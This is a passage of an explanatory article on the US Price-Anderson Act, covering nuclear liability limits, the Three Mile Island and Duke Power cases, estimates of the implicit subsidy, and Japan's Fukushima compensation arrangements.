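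The President therefore has a definite duty with a deadline, but Congress has promised only to do whatever is "determined to be necessary," and it decides what that is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the commitment cautiously, as one "to determine whether additional disaster relief is required." Congress could approve the whole $83.7 billion, approve part of it, or reject every plan. Victims could not sue for the difference, because one Congress cannot force a later one to spend money. In 1988 Congress also ordered a presidential commission to study how to compensate victims in full, but the law still provides no source of money for damages above the limit.

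For small reactors and the Energy Department's contractors, the same law requires the government to sign indemnity contracts, and it lets agencies sign them before Congress has appropriated the money. No similar contract covers losses above the limit at a large commercial plant. Under the U.S. Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides indemnity only where it requires less than $560 million of insurance, and large reactors have many times that. The Congressional Research Service's statement that the commission indemnifies its reactor licensees against awards above the limit could therefore wrongly suggest that the Treasury already guarantees the excess.

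The limit does not fully protect reactor owners. The law expressly leaves Congress free to tax them to fund a compensation plan, so their share of a very large loss could grow after the accident if Congress taxed them instead of the general public.

### Small reactors and Energy Department contractors

The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts owes no retrospective premiums. The owner buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of private insurance, depending on the reactor's size and the number of people nearby, and the federal government indemnifies the owner for up to $500 million more. Total liability cannot exceed $560 million, a limit Congress chose in 1957 that does not rise with inflation. Universities and other nonprofit schools with reactors need no insurance. The government indemnifies them for claims above $250,000, again up to $500 million.

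Because of the 100-megawatt threshold, two plants' liability limits can differ far more than their output. NuScale Power, an American reactor company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, or 462 megawatts in all. Because each reactor is below the threshold, one insurance policy of at most $74 million could cover the whole plant, and the $560 million limit would apply. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would have the full $16.3 billion limit. Its neighbors would have about 29 times as much money available, although the plant would generate only about one and a half times as much electricity.

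Congress has also reduced what some plants with several small reactors must contribute. A plant counts as a single reactor if each of its reactors has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of the six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $165.9 million after an accident, instead of $995.6 million.

The government, rather than the industry, covers contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear facilities. The department must indemnify every contractor whose work involves a risk of nuclear liability, up to a limit that reached $16.6 billion with the 2023 inflation adjustment. It can require contractors to buy some insurance first. The limit for accidents abroad is $2 billion. Congress raised it from $500 million in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 (Public Law 118-47), which also extended Price-Anderson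 to 2065. The department's fines on a nonprofit contractor for breaking safety rules cannot exceed the fees the contractor earns in a year.

New reactor types may shift more of the risk to the government. In May 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed licensing large numbers of very small reactors, with outputs from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. An operating license could take as little as six to twelve months. The proposal includes changes to the commission's insurance regulations, and an executive order requires a final rule by November 23, 2026, but only Congress can change the $560 million limit. Under the rules in force in 2025, any number of these reactors could start up without adding to the shared fund. If they replaced large reactors that closed, the fund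 would shrink and the government would indemnify a larger part of the industry.

Some developers are avoiding the commission's licensing process. In August the Department of Energy (2025) chose 11 advanced reactor projects to proceed under its own authorization, aiming to have at least three test reactors running by July 4, 2026. The companies work under "other transaction agreements" (Nuclear News, *DOE signs two more OTAs in Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). The law requires the department to indemnify people who work under a "contract" with it, unless the commission's insurance and indemnity rules already apply to the work. If these agreements count as contracts, the government must cover the developers' liability up to $16.6 billion. Otherwise, the developers may face accident claims without the indemnity or the liability limit.

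## What injured people lose and gain, and how the Supreme Court judged the exchange

The Price-Anderson Act takes some rights away from people injured in a nuclear accident and gives them others. The table compares their position after an accident at a large power reactor with that of people injured by, say, a chemical plant.

| | Ordinary tort law | Price-Anderson Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most that victims can collect | Whatever the defendants own or have insured | About $16.3 billion in total |
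| Source of the money | The defendants, if they are solvent | Insurance and a shared fund that the law requires in advance |
| Punitive damages | Available in most states | Unavailable if the government is indemnifying the defendant |
| Court | Often several state and federal courts | The federal district court where the accident happened |
| Proof of carelessness | Necessary unless the state applies strict liability | Unnecessary after a severe release |
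| Money before a settlement | Rare | Insurers can pay immediate expenses |

Losing the right to collect more than the limit hurts victims only if the damage exceeds the limit and a defendant still has assets that a court could have reached. In that case, the loss could be severe. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a comment on the *Duke Power* case, warned that under the $560 million limit then in force, victims of an accident causing many billions of dollars in damage might collect ten cents on the dollar or less.

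People who accept emergency payments keep all their claims, but the payments count toward whatever they later win. Since 1988 the law has also covered precautionary evacuations, in which officials tell people to leave because a release seems imminent, even if none follows. The law does not cover damage to the plant itself, harm from an act of war, or injuries to on-site workers that workers' compensation covers.

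### Many possible defendants, one source of money

In most countries with nuclear power, victims can sue only the plant's operator, an arrangement lawyers call legal channeling. Under the American system, called economic channeling, victims can sue anyone responsible, including the reactor's designer, but the operator's coverage pays the claims.

Suppose a jury blames a $900 million accident on a valve company with $2 million in assets (the figures are invented). The victims would collect the whole $900 million, $500 million from the site's insurance and $400 million from the fund, and the valve company would pay nothing. If General Electric had made the valve, it would also pay nothing, and the victims could not collect damages above the limit from it, however much money it had. So channeling helps victims most when the company at fault is poor, and can cost them money when the company is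 rich and the damage exceeds the limit.

### When defendants give up their defenses

The 1957 law left each state to decide whether victims of a reactor accident had to prove carelessness. According to Environmental Law Reporter, it had become clear by the mid-1960s that compensation under state law would be inconsistent and might be unavailable. Congress responded in 1966 by requiring everyone who might be liable to agree in advance to waive certain defenses.

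The waiver of defenses applies only if the regulator formally finds that an accident was large enough to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Defendants can then no longer argue that they were careful, or that the victim was careless or knowingly took the risk. They also cannot claim immunity as a government body or charity, or rely on a state filing deadline that would cut short the victim's three years to sue. But victims must still prove that the accident caused their injury and how much money they are owed for it. A defendant can also still argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage.

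For a commercial plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether an extraordinary nuclear occurrence has happened, and no court can review its decision. Its regulations contain two tests, and an accident must meet both:

- The release must be substantial. For example, someone outside the site could have received a dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body or 30 rem to the thyroid. Heavy contamination of land outside the site can also meet this test.
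- The harm must be substantial. Radiation must put at least five people outside the site in the hospital or kill them within 30 days, or the accident must do at least $5 million of damage off-site. Smaller totals are enough if the losses fall heavily on one person or on 50 or more people.

An accident could therefore close businesses and empty towns without triggering the waiver, if it released little radiation.

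### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began on March 28, 1979. Two days later Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The insurance pools sent adjusters to the area and gave families cash for food and lodging before anyone had filed a lawsuit. They asked only that people return what they did not spend, and some did. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 people for lost wages. These early payments totaled about $1.3 million.

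Residents and businesses settled a class action in 1981 for $25 million, of which $20 million was for economic losses and $5 million set up a public health fund. The system worked well for people who had lost income or paid for a motel room, because the money was available and the most urgent payments arrived within days.

In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It estimated that a person standing at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 0.1 rem, under 1/200 of the threshold in its first test. The class settlement was five times the $5 million threshold in the second test, although a settlement is not a finding of damage. An accident must meet both tests, so the low dose was enough to rule out the designation, and the companies kept all their defenses.

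About 2,000 people sued over cancers and other illnesses. At first, their suits could not all go to one federal court, because the law then gave federal courts jurisdiction only after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. In 1988, Congress extended federal jurisdiction to every nuclear accident and applied the change to suits already under way. Some plaintiffs had sued in Mississippi, which allowed more time to file than Pennsylvania did. But the 1988 law required the court to apply the rules of the state where the accident happened, so a federal appeals court held that they had filed too late.

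In 1995 the Third Circuit held that federal limits on radiation releases set the companies' duty of care. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that the plant had exceeded those limits and that the radiation had made them ill. In 1996 Judge Sylvia Rambo dismissed the first ten cases chosen for trial because the plaintiffs lacked enough admissible evidence that they had received harmful doses. The Third Circuit upheld that ruling in 1999 but let the other plaintiffs continue, since they had not agreed to be bound by the outcome of those ten cases. The litigation ended in 2003 without a verdict that the accident had made anyone ill.

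The waiver would probably not have changed the outcome of these suits, because they failed on causation, which the waiver does not cover. The estimated doses were low, which suggests that most of the illnesses had other causes. But causation would also be hard to prove after a much larger release, because cancer is common and it is usually impossible to tell from a tumor whether radiation caused it. Some people whom the accident had made ill would therefore be unable to prove it.

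### Silkwood and punitive damages

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a plutonium fuel plant that Kerr-McGee, an energy company, ran near Crescent, Oklahoma. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her body over three days, and then in her apartment. She died in a car crash later that month. Her father sued Kerr-McGee on behalf of her estate, and a jury awarded $505,000 for personal injury and property damage and $10 million in punitive damages.

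Kerr-McGee argued that the punitive award conflicted with federal law, because the Supreme Court had held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, and a jury that punishes a company for unsafe conduct is in effect regulating it. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court ruled for Silkwood's estate by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote that when Congress passed and amended the Price-Anderson Act, it assumed that injured people could sue under state tort law, which traditionally included punitive damages. He acknowledged some tension between exclusive federal regulation and state damages, but concluded that Congress had been willing to tolerate it. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that the award let a jury with no expertise second-guess the federal regulator.

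The Price-Anderson Act did not apply to Silkwood's own claim because the government had not yet extended coverage to plutonium plants. The case went back to the lower courts on other issues, and Kerr-McGee settled it for $1.38 million in 1986.

In 1988, Congress barred some of the punitive damages that *Silkwood* had allowed. The U.S. Code prohibits them only against a defendant "on behalf of whom the United States is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement that covers the accident. This protects the Energy Department's contractors, because the department indemnifies them and taxpayers would otherwise pay the damages. It can also protect the owners of small reactors. It does not protect the owners of large commercial reactors, because private insurers and other reactor owners pay for accidents there.

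The wording of the ban on punitive damages leaves some doubt about small reactors. If private insurance covered the whole loss, the government would owe nothing, and a victim could argue that the ban did not apply. At large reactors, a punitive award would probably count toward the liability limit, because the limit covers any legal liability from the accident. After a very large accident, a punitive award to one victim could therefore reduce what was left to compensate the others.

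### The suit against Duke Power

In the early 1970s Duke Power was building two nuclear plants near Charlotte, North Carolina: McGuire, on Lake Norman, and Catawba, across the state line on Lake Wylie. About 1.5 million people lived within 50 miles of each. In 1973 the Carolina Environmental Study Group, a local labor union and 40 people who lived nearby sued Duke and the federal regulator. They asked the court only to declare the liability limit unconstitutional, not to award them money.

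A federal court can hear a case only from people who have suffered or face an injury that it could remedy. There had been no accident, so nobody had lost any compensation. The plaintiffs pointed instead to the effects of normal operation, including small releases of radiation, and warm water that would spoil parts of the lakes for swimming and boating. They argued that the plants, and therefore these effects, would not exist without the Act. So a case about compensation depended partly on whether the Act had caused the plants to be built.

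James McMillan, the federal trial judge, heard four days of evidence in 1976 and toured McGuire, where the engineers' competence impressed him. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, decided in March 1977, he found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the Act.

The evidence for this was stronger for suppliers than for Duke. W. S. Lee, a Duke vice president, testified that the company would try to go ahead without the Act and that he would recommend doing so, but he worried that investors and suppliers would refuse. Ingersoll-Rand had told Congress in 1975 that it would have to stop supplying key components. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which made tiny parts for nuclear plants and believed it was their only supplier, said it would probably stop bidding. These companies had a small stake in nuclear power but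 could have faced enormous claims. Their testimony is a good reason to protect suppliers, but a law could do that and still leave the utility fully liable.

At the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing in March 1978, a lawyer defending the Price-Anderson Act argued that if any law had caused the plants to be built, it was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the industry to private companies. The 1954 law was necessary, but the Price-Anderson Act could also have been necessary.

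### How likely was a loss above the limit?

Most of the testimony before McMillan was about accident risks. The Rasmussen Report of 1975 put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Duke's four new reactors would run for about 160 reactor-years in all, so the chance that at least one would melt was roughly

$$\frac{160}{20{,}000} = 0.8\%.$$

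The report allowed for an error of up to a factor of five in either direction, so the chance could have been as high as 4 percent. But most core melts would not cause the worst damage. The report estimated that an average one would cause $400 million in property damage. The worst accident it considered would cause 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion in property damage, with an estimated chance of only 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

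The average figure is $160 million below the $560 million limit, but it leaves out deaths and illness. The same average accident would cause about 400 fatal cancers over thirty years. McMillan noted that courts sometimes awarded more than $1 million for a single death or disability. At $1 million each, awards for 160 deaths would have used up the difference, if the families could prove what had caused the deaths.

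Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the report understated the chance of a core melt by about a factor of ten. The Environmental Protection Agency concluded that it understated the overall risk by a factor between one and several hundred. McMillan did not choose a number, writing that "the court is not a bookie." He found that by either side's estimate, an accident above the limit was a real possibility and "not the kind of risk which responsible government or business places upon bystanders."

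### Why McMillan struck the limit down

McMillan held that the limit violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, for three reasons. He found no rational relationship between the $560 million and the likely losses. He thought a low ceiling would weaken the companies' incentive to be careful. And he concluded that victims received no fair exchange, or quid pro quo, for the claims they lost.

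Duke and the government had compared the Act to workers' compensation, in which employees give up the right to sue their employer but receive set benefits without proving fault. McMillan thought the companies had given up almost nothing by waiving their defenses. North Carolina already applied strict liability to rock blasting, quarrying and sonic booms, and he expected its courts to apply it to a reactor too. An injured worker knows what benefits to expect, but a reactor victim's share would depend on how many other people were hurt. A treaty limited airline passengers' claims, but passengers could choose not to fly, and people who lived near a reactor had no such choice. He expected long delays because a judge had to approve payments above 15 percent of the limit. The limit applied even if the company had been grossly negligent or acted willfully.

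He gave no weight to Congress's promise to act after a larger disaster, writing that the idea would please Mr. Micawber, the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up.

McMillan also held that the Act denied equal protection, because it put the cost of a national benefit on people who happened to live where the radioactive material fell. He suggested that Congress could instead make power companies share the cost through a common pool, or pay victims from the Treasury. Congress had already begun to set up such a pool, and by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, reactor owners would have contributed $315 million of the $560 million available after an accident. But their contributions counted toward the $560 million limit, so victims still could not collect more.

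### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

On June 26, 1978, in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.*, the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Burger and the five justices who joined his opinion acknowledged that tests and studies had not entirely ruled out a major accident, but they found the liability limit constitutional.

The outcome depended largely on the choice of legal test. McMillan had asked whether victims were reasonably certain to receive just compensation, while Burger applied the test for economic regulation and asked only whether Congress had acted irrationally. Once he accepted that the limit encouraged private companies to build reactors, the plaintiffs could win this part of the case only by showing that $560 million was an irrational figure.

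Burger admitted that any figure would be arbitrary in a sense, since nobody could calculate the right one. He upheld the $560 million limit because he considered a larger loss an "extremely remote possibility" and because Congress had promised to act if one occurred. Environmental Law Reporter criticized him for "blithely declaring" that nobody could ever know whether the fund would cover every conceivable loss. That declaration is hard to reconcile with his view that a larger loss was extremely remote, because estimating the chance of such a loss requires knowing something about how severe accidents would be, as well as how rare they are.

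The promise helps show that Congress did not act irrationally, since a legislature can reasonably set an initial amount and expect to add more. But it is weaker evidence that the exchange was fair, because victims cannot enforce the promise.

Burger answered McMillan's concern about safety by saying that the limit did not change the licensing process and that a severe accident could bankrupt the utility. He also rejected the equal protection claim, holding that the need to encourage private investment justified treating victims of nuclear accidents differently from other injured people.

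Burger doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims a substitute for their old rights. He did not decide that point, because he found that the assured fund and the waiver of defenses were a reasonably just substitute. He thought the waiver spared victims the delay and uncertainty of litigating strict liability, even if state courts would probably apply it. He also doubted that the claims procedure would be slower than thousands of ordinary lawsuits.

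Burger had reason to call state law uncertain, since McMillan himself acknowledged that North Carolina's courts had never applied strict liability to a nuclear plant. But the Three Mile Island cases later exposed a problem that neither judge had foreseen. After an accident too small to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, victims may have to prove more than they would have under the state law McMillan described, because the waiver does not apply and the Third Circuit replaced state rules on fault with a duty based on federal release limits.

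Nine months after the decision, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted. The accident supported both McMillan's view that a core melt was a real danger and Burger's view that the damage would probably stay below the limit, but one accident is not enough to establish how often the damage would exceed it.

### What the Court did not decide

Three justices agreed that McMillan's decision could not stand but thought the Court should not have decided whether the limit was constitutional. Justice Potter Stewart objected that an interest in a lake's temperature had nothing to do with compensation for an accident that had not happened. If the Court had followed him, the limit would have stayed in force without a ruling that it was constitutional.

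A homeowner with losses above the limit might still have a claim against the Treasury. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary of *Duke Power*, the Act does not remove people's right to sue the government on that ground under an older law, the Tucker Act, but the Court did not decide whether such a claim could succeed. The claim would be uncertain because the homeowner would have to show that limiting a claim against a private company amounts to a taking by the government.

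More fundamentally, the Court did not decide whether the danger was worth accepting. It had explained its reasons for not judging such questions in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided less than three months earlier, on April 3, 1978. An appeals court had sent the licenses for two nuclear plants back to the regulator, partly because it thought the regulator had not examined the dangers of nuclear waste thoroughly enough. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court had improperly intruded on the regulator's decisions. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) quotes the Supreme Court's complaint of "judicial intervention run riot."

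In that opinion, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that nuclear energy might or might not become a cheap and safe source of power, but that "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy." He added that the choice might prove wrong, and that Congress or the states would have to judge that.

*Vermont Yankee* was about how agencies issue licenses rather than about compensation, but it helps explain *Duke Power*. In both cases the Court took the view that Congress had already decided to run the risk, and declined to reconsider that decision. That is a reasonable division of labor between judges and legislators, but it makes *Duke Power* poor evidence that the risk was justified. A law passes the Court's test if a rational legislature could have chosen it, even if the choice was bad. The Court also did not decide whether people near a plant had consented to the danger, which is a moral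 question as well as a legal one.

### Was it a fair exchange?

The best criticism of the exchange is that Congress could give victims the same benefits without the cap. It could require the same insurance and shared fund, waive the same defenses and send every claim to the same court without limiting what a solvent company owes. McMillan applied this argument to accidents caused by companies with little money, saying that a fair plan could provide those payments just as well. Germany has had such a system since 1985. Operators must carry a fixed amount of financial cover, but their liability has no limit.

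The law's defenders reply that people near a plant are still better off with the law than without it. *Nuclear liability and the Price--Anderson Act* argues that premiums paid after an accident and the waiver of defenses protect the public better. The article criticizes proposals to let ordinary tort suits continue above the $560 million limit, and it favors extending the Act's approach to other dangers instead of abolishing the Act.

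Each side is comparing the Act with a different alternative. Suppose that an accident does $30 billion of damage and that the only company at fault is a utility with $10 billion that a court could reach (the figures are invented). Ignoring legal costs and the utility's own premium, victims would collect:

| Legal system | Total collected | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law with $500 million of insurance | $10.5 billion | 35 percent |
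| The Price-Anderson Act | $16.3 billion | 54 percent |
| The same insurance and fund, without a cap | $26.3 billion | 88 percent |

Compared with ordinary tort law, the Act gives these victims an extra $5.8 billion. It would leave them worse off only if the companies at fault had more than about $15.8 billion that a court could reach. But compared with the same fund without a cap, the Act costs them $10 billion, which stays with the utility.

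The fair comparison depends on whether the industry would have accepted the fund without the cap. If companies would have refused to build, as they told Congress, the system in the last row was never available for privately owned plants. But then the people near McGuire and Catawba would have faced no danger from those plants either, unless the government had built reactors there itself. The defenders' argument is stronger for plants that already exist, but weaker as a reason to keep the cap for large utilities today, because Congress could protect suppliers by making the utility the only party victims can sue, as other countries do.

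## Who pays above the limit: estimates for the United States and the experience of Japan

The liability limit saves reactor owners money even if no accident ever happens, because they do not have to insure against losses above it. Economists call this benefit an implicit subsidy. The public bears the risk of those losses, although the Treasury pays the owners nothing directly.

Not everyone calls the liability limit a subsidy. Benjamin Zycher, an economist, argued in 1992 that the government would subsidize the industry only if an accident exceeded the limit. Anthony Heyes of the University of London replied in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that electricity prices already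 include the cost of Price-Anderson coverage. They do include the cost of the insurance and the shared fund, but the subsidy comes from the losses those do not cover.

### The expected loss above the limit

The usual way to measure the subsidy is to take each possible accident, multiply the damage above the limit by the yearly chance of that accident, and add up the results:

$$S = \sum_i p_i \times \max(D_i - L,\ 0),$$

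where $p_i$ is the chance that accident $i$ happens at one reactor in one year, $D_i$ is the damage it does to the public, and $L$ is the liability limit. Accidents below the limit add nothing, because the owners and their insurers pay for them.

Suppose that only one kind of accident could exceed the limit, that it would do $200 billion of damage, and that its chance is 1 in 100,000 a year. With the 2025 limit of $16.3 billion, the subsidy is

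$$\frac{\$200 \text{ billion} - \$16.3 \text{ billion}}{100{,}000} \approx \$1.8 \text{ million}$$

per reactor per year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this comes to roughly 0.02 cents per kilowatt-hour. Other probabilities give very different answers:

| Yearly chance of the accident | Subsidy per reactor per year | Per kilowatt-hour |
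|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $18.4 million | 0.23 cents |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.8 million | 0.023 cents |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $184,000 | 0.0023 cents |

The calculation is simple, but it depends on the probability of a disaster, which the Brookhaven scientists said in 1957 that nobody knew.

### Estimates from $600,000 to $60 million

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the missing probabilities from insurance prices. Insurers sold coverage for the first $160 million of damage, and their premiums reflected how often they expected to pay. Dubin and Rothwell combined this evidence with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They fitted a log-logistic curve through both to estimate the chance of every loss in between. On such a curve, the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its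 size grows. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million limit, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts, however, as Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed in a comment. They assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million, but the insurers would pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Part of the premium therefore covered large accidents. By attributing the whole premium to small accidents, Dubin and Rothwell overestimated how common those were, and their fitted curve then gave too high a chance of losses above the limit as well. Heyes and Liston-Heyes concluded that the original estimates were four to ten times too high.

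*Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) gave the corrected figures as about $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it. It used an expected insurance payout of $280,000 per reactor per year and a chance of 8 in 10 million that a reactor would do at least $10 billion of damage.

Even the corrected figures look too large for those inputs. If accidents of $10 billion or more cost $100 billion on average, a chance of 8 in 10 million makes the expected loss above a $7 billion limit only about $74,000 a year. For the expected loss to reach $2.3 million, those accidents would have to cost nearly $3 trillion on average, or accidents between $7 billion and $10 billion would have to be hundreds of times as common as all larger ones.

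The problem may come from the fitting method. For each of the two pieces of evidence, Heyes and Liston-Heyes divided the value on the curve by the observed value. They then looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios close to one, a test they took from Dubin and Rothwell. This test does not ensure that both ratios are close to one, although they wrote that it does. A curve that implies twice the right insurance payout and half the right chance of disaster also passes.

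Their results for Canada show a similar problem. They applied the method to a reactor at the Darlington station in Ontario, where the operator's liability was capped at 75 million Canadian dollars. In ten scenarios, the subsidy ranged from 0.67 million to 208 million Canadian dollars per reactor per year. When they made a $10 billion accident ten times as likely, the subsidy rose by only 11 percent. It should rise much more under a formula that multiplies damage by probability, unless other accidents account for nearly all of the subsidy.

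Heyes later warned readers not to rely on either set of estimates. The method, he wrote in Regulation, assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true risk and has priced it correctly, and "no such person exists." He thought the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but he probably got the units wrong. Even the low end would come to about $39 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. He also gave his own corrected estimate of $2.3 million a year as 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but for a reactor of that size it is only about 0.03 cents.

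In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy from engineering studies instead of premiums. Its *Results and Implications of the Analysis* took accident probabilities from a federal study of the Surry plant in Virginia and inferred injuries and property damage from an older study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The resulting subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant, though the office cautioned that this was not a precise estimate.

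The arithmetic printed with this estimate does not work either. The Congressional Budget Office describes an accident that does $500 billion of damage and happens 3 times in 100 million years, which gives an expected loss of $15,000 a year, not $600,000. The larger figure may include accidents that the text does not list, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The main conclusion holds in either case, because the office calculated that even a premium of $6 million a year would add only about 1 percent to the cost of the electricity.

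| Estimate | Liability limit | Subsidy per reactor per year | Evidence for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million | Insurance premiums and one worst-case estimate |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million | The same |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million | The same, with the insurance terms corrected |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million | The same, with the insurance terms corrected |
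| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million | Engineering studies of two plants |

The estimates are in dollars from different years, but inflation explains little of the gap. The misread contracts account for most of the difference between the two academic estimates. The Budget Office's figure is lower mainly because it used engineers' estimates of severe accidents instead of extrapolating from premiums for small ones. It also used a higher limit, but this mattered little for a $500 billion accident. Raising the limit from the old $10 billion to the present $16.3 billion would reduce the uncovered loss only from $490 billion to about $484 billion.

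Critics of the Act may use the same damage figures as the Budget Office. NIRS, for example, cites a worst case of $313 billion from a 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories, apparently the same study that the Budget Office used for Limerick. The two sides differ mostly over whether to multiply such a loss by its tiny probability. The Budget Office made its estimate three years before the Fukushima accident, and no later official estimate seems to have replaced it.

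### What an average leaves out

A 1 percent yearly chance of an uncovered $184 million loss and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an uncovered $184 billion loss have the same expected value, about $1.8 million a year. But the government could pay for the smaller loss out of an ordinary disaster budget, while the larger one would require emergency legislation and new taxes or borrowing. Much of the larger loss might also consist of deaths and abandoned towns, which money does not restore.

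If the government charged the fair premium of $1.8 million a year for each of the 95 covered reactors and saved the money, it would have about $7 billion after forty years, before interest. The chance of at least one accident that left victims $184 billion short during that time would be roughly 4 percent. After such an accident, the savings would cover about one twenty-fifth of the shortfall.

A private insurer could not wait forty years, because the accident might happen in the first year. Investors would have to keep the whole $184 billion available and would want a return on it. At 2 percent (an invented figure), that return would cost $3.7 billion a year, or about $39 million for each of the 95 reactors. This is about twenty times the expected loss, even though all the reactors share the same capital. The Budget Office defined the subsidy as the extra premium that owners would pay for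 full coverage, but its estimate includes only the expected loss, not the cost of keeping the money available.

More fundamentally, Bizet and Lévêque argue in *Assessing the risks of nuclear accidents* that expected cost is a poor measure of nuclear risk because both the probability of a disaster and its monetary cost are highly uncertain. When estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred, so do the resulting estimates of expected cost.

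The formula can also overstate how much the limit helps the owner. As American Nuclear Insurers told Congress in 2001, a company can lose no more than it owns, even without a cap. If a utility had $20 billion in assets that a court could reach, abolishing the limit would expose it to at most $20 billion of a $200 billion loss. At an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, the limit is worth no more than $200,000 a year to the utility. The public would bear most of the $1.8 million with or without the limit.

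Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, adds that an owner can close a plant rather than accept liability that exceeds the plant's value. If a plant earns $50 million a year and full liability would cost it $80 million (again invented figures), the owner would shut it down. The limit would then be worth $50 million to the owner, the profit it would otherwise lose. This lowers the estimate of the owner's benefit, but not the danger to the plant's neighbors while it keeps running.

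### Fukushima and a law without a ceiling

Japan's nuclear liability law dates from 1961 and has never limited what a reactor operator owes. The operator must pay for all damage from an accident, whether or not the operator was careless, and victims cannot sue the reactor's suppliers under that law. Heyes and Liston-Heyes list Japan among the countries with a cap, perhaps because its law also requires a fixed amount of insurance or other financial security. In 2011 that amount was 120 billion yen (about $1.5 billion at the time) for a large plant.

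On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three of its reactors melted down. Private nuclear insurance in Japan excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, which the government covered under an indemnity contract for which the operator paid a fee. But the contract covered losses only up to the amount of coverage required, and the losses were soon many times larger.

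The law exempts an operator from liability after an exceptionally severe natural disaster, but the government did not accept that this exemption applied to TEPCO. That left the company owing more than it could pay. Bankruptcy would have put the victims' compensation at risk, because TEPCO's bondholders had a prior claim on its assets. The company also supplied electricity to Tokyo and had to bring the damaged reactors under control.

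A general provision of the 1961 law already allowed the government, with the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament, to help an operator whose liability exceeded the required security. The U.S. Congress made a similar promise in 1975, but in Japan the aid goes to an operator that still owes the full amount. In August 2011 the Diet passed a law creating a public compensation body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation.

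The government gives the compensation body special bonds, which the body exchanges for cash when TEPCO needs money. The body grants the cash to TEPCO, which pays the claimants. To repay the government, the body collects yearly levies from all the utilities that own reactors, and an additional levy from TEPCO when the company can afford it. Before the accident, Japan's other utilities had no arrangement like the American one, in which reactor owners know in advance that they may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant and know the most they could owe.

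By August 2026, TEPCO had received 188.9 billion yen under its indemnity contracts and 11,552.4 billion yen in grants from the compensation body (TEPCO, 2026). The total was about 11.7 trillion yen, or some $86 billion at the 2022 exchange rate. TEPCO was then requesting money for the 172nd time because its payments to claimants were about to exceed that total. The indemnity that the government had arranged before the accident covered 1.6 percent of the total.

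By April 2025, businesses and other organizations had received about 7.4 trillion yen and individuals about 3.5 trillion, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Another 447 billion yen had gone to people claiming for losses from voluntary evacuation, in nearly two million cases with an average payment of about 225,000 yen. The amounts include some decontamination costs.

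TEPCO could not have paid these claims from its earnings in any reasonable time. In its January 2026 business plan, the company expects compensation to reach 13.67 trillion yen and forecasts ordinary income of 168.3 billion yen for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a summary by the investor-information site Japan IR (2026). At that rate, compensation would take about 81 years of income, not counting the cost of dismantling the plant.

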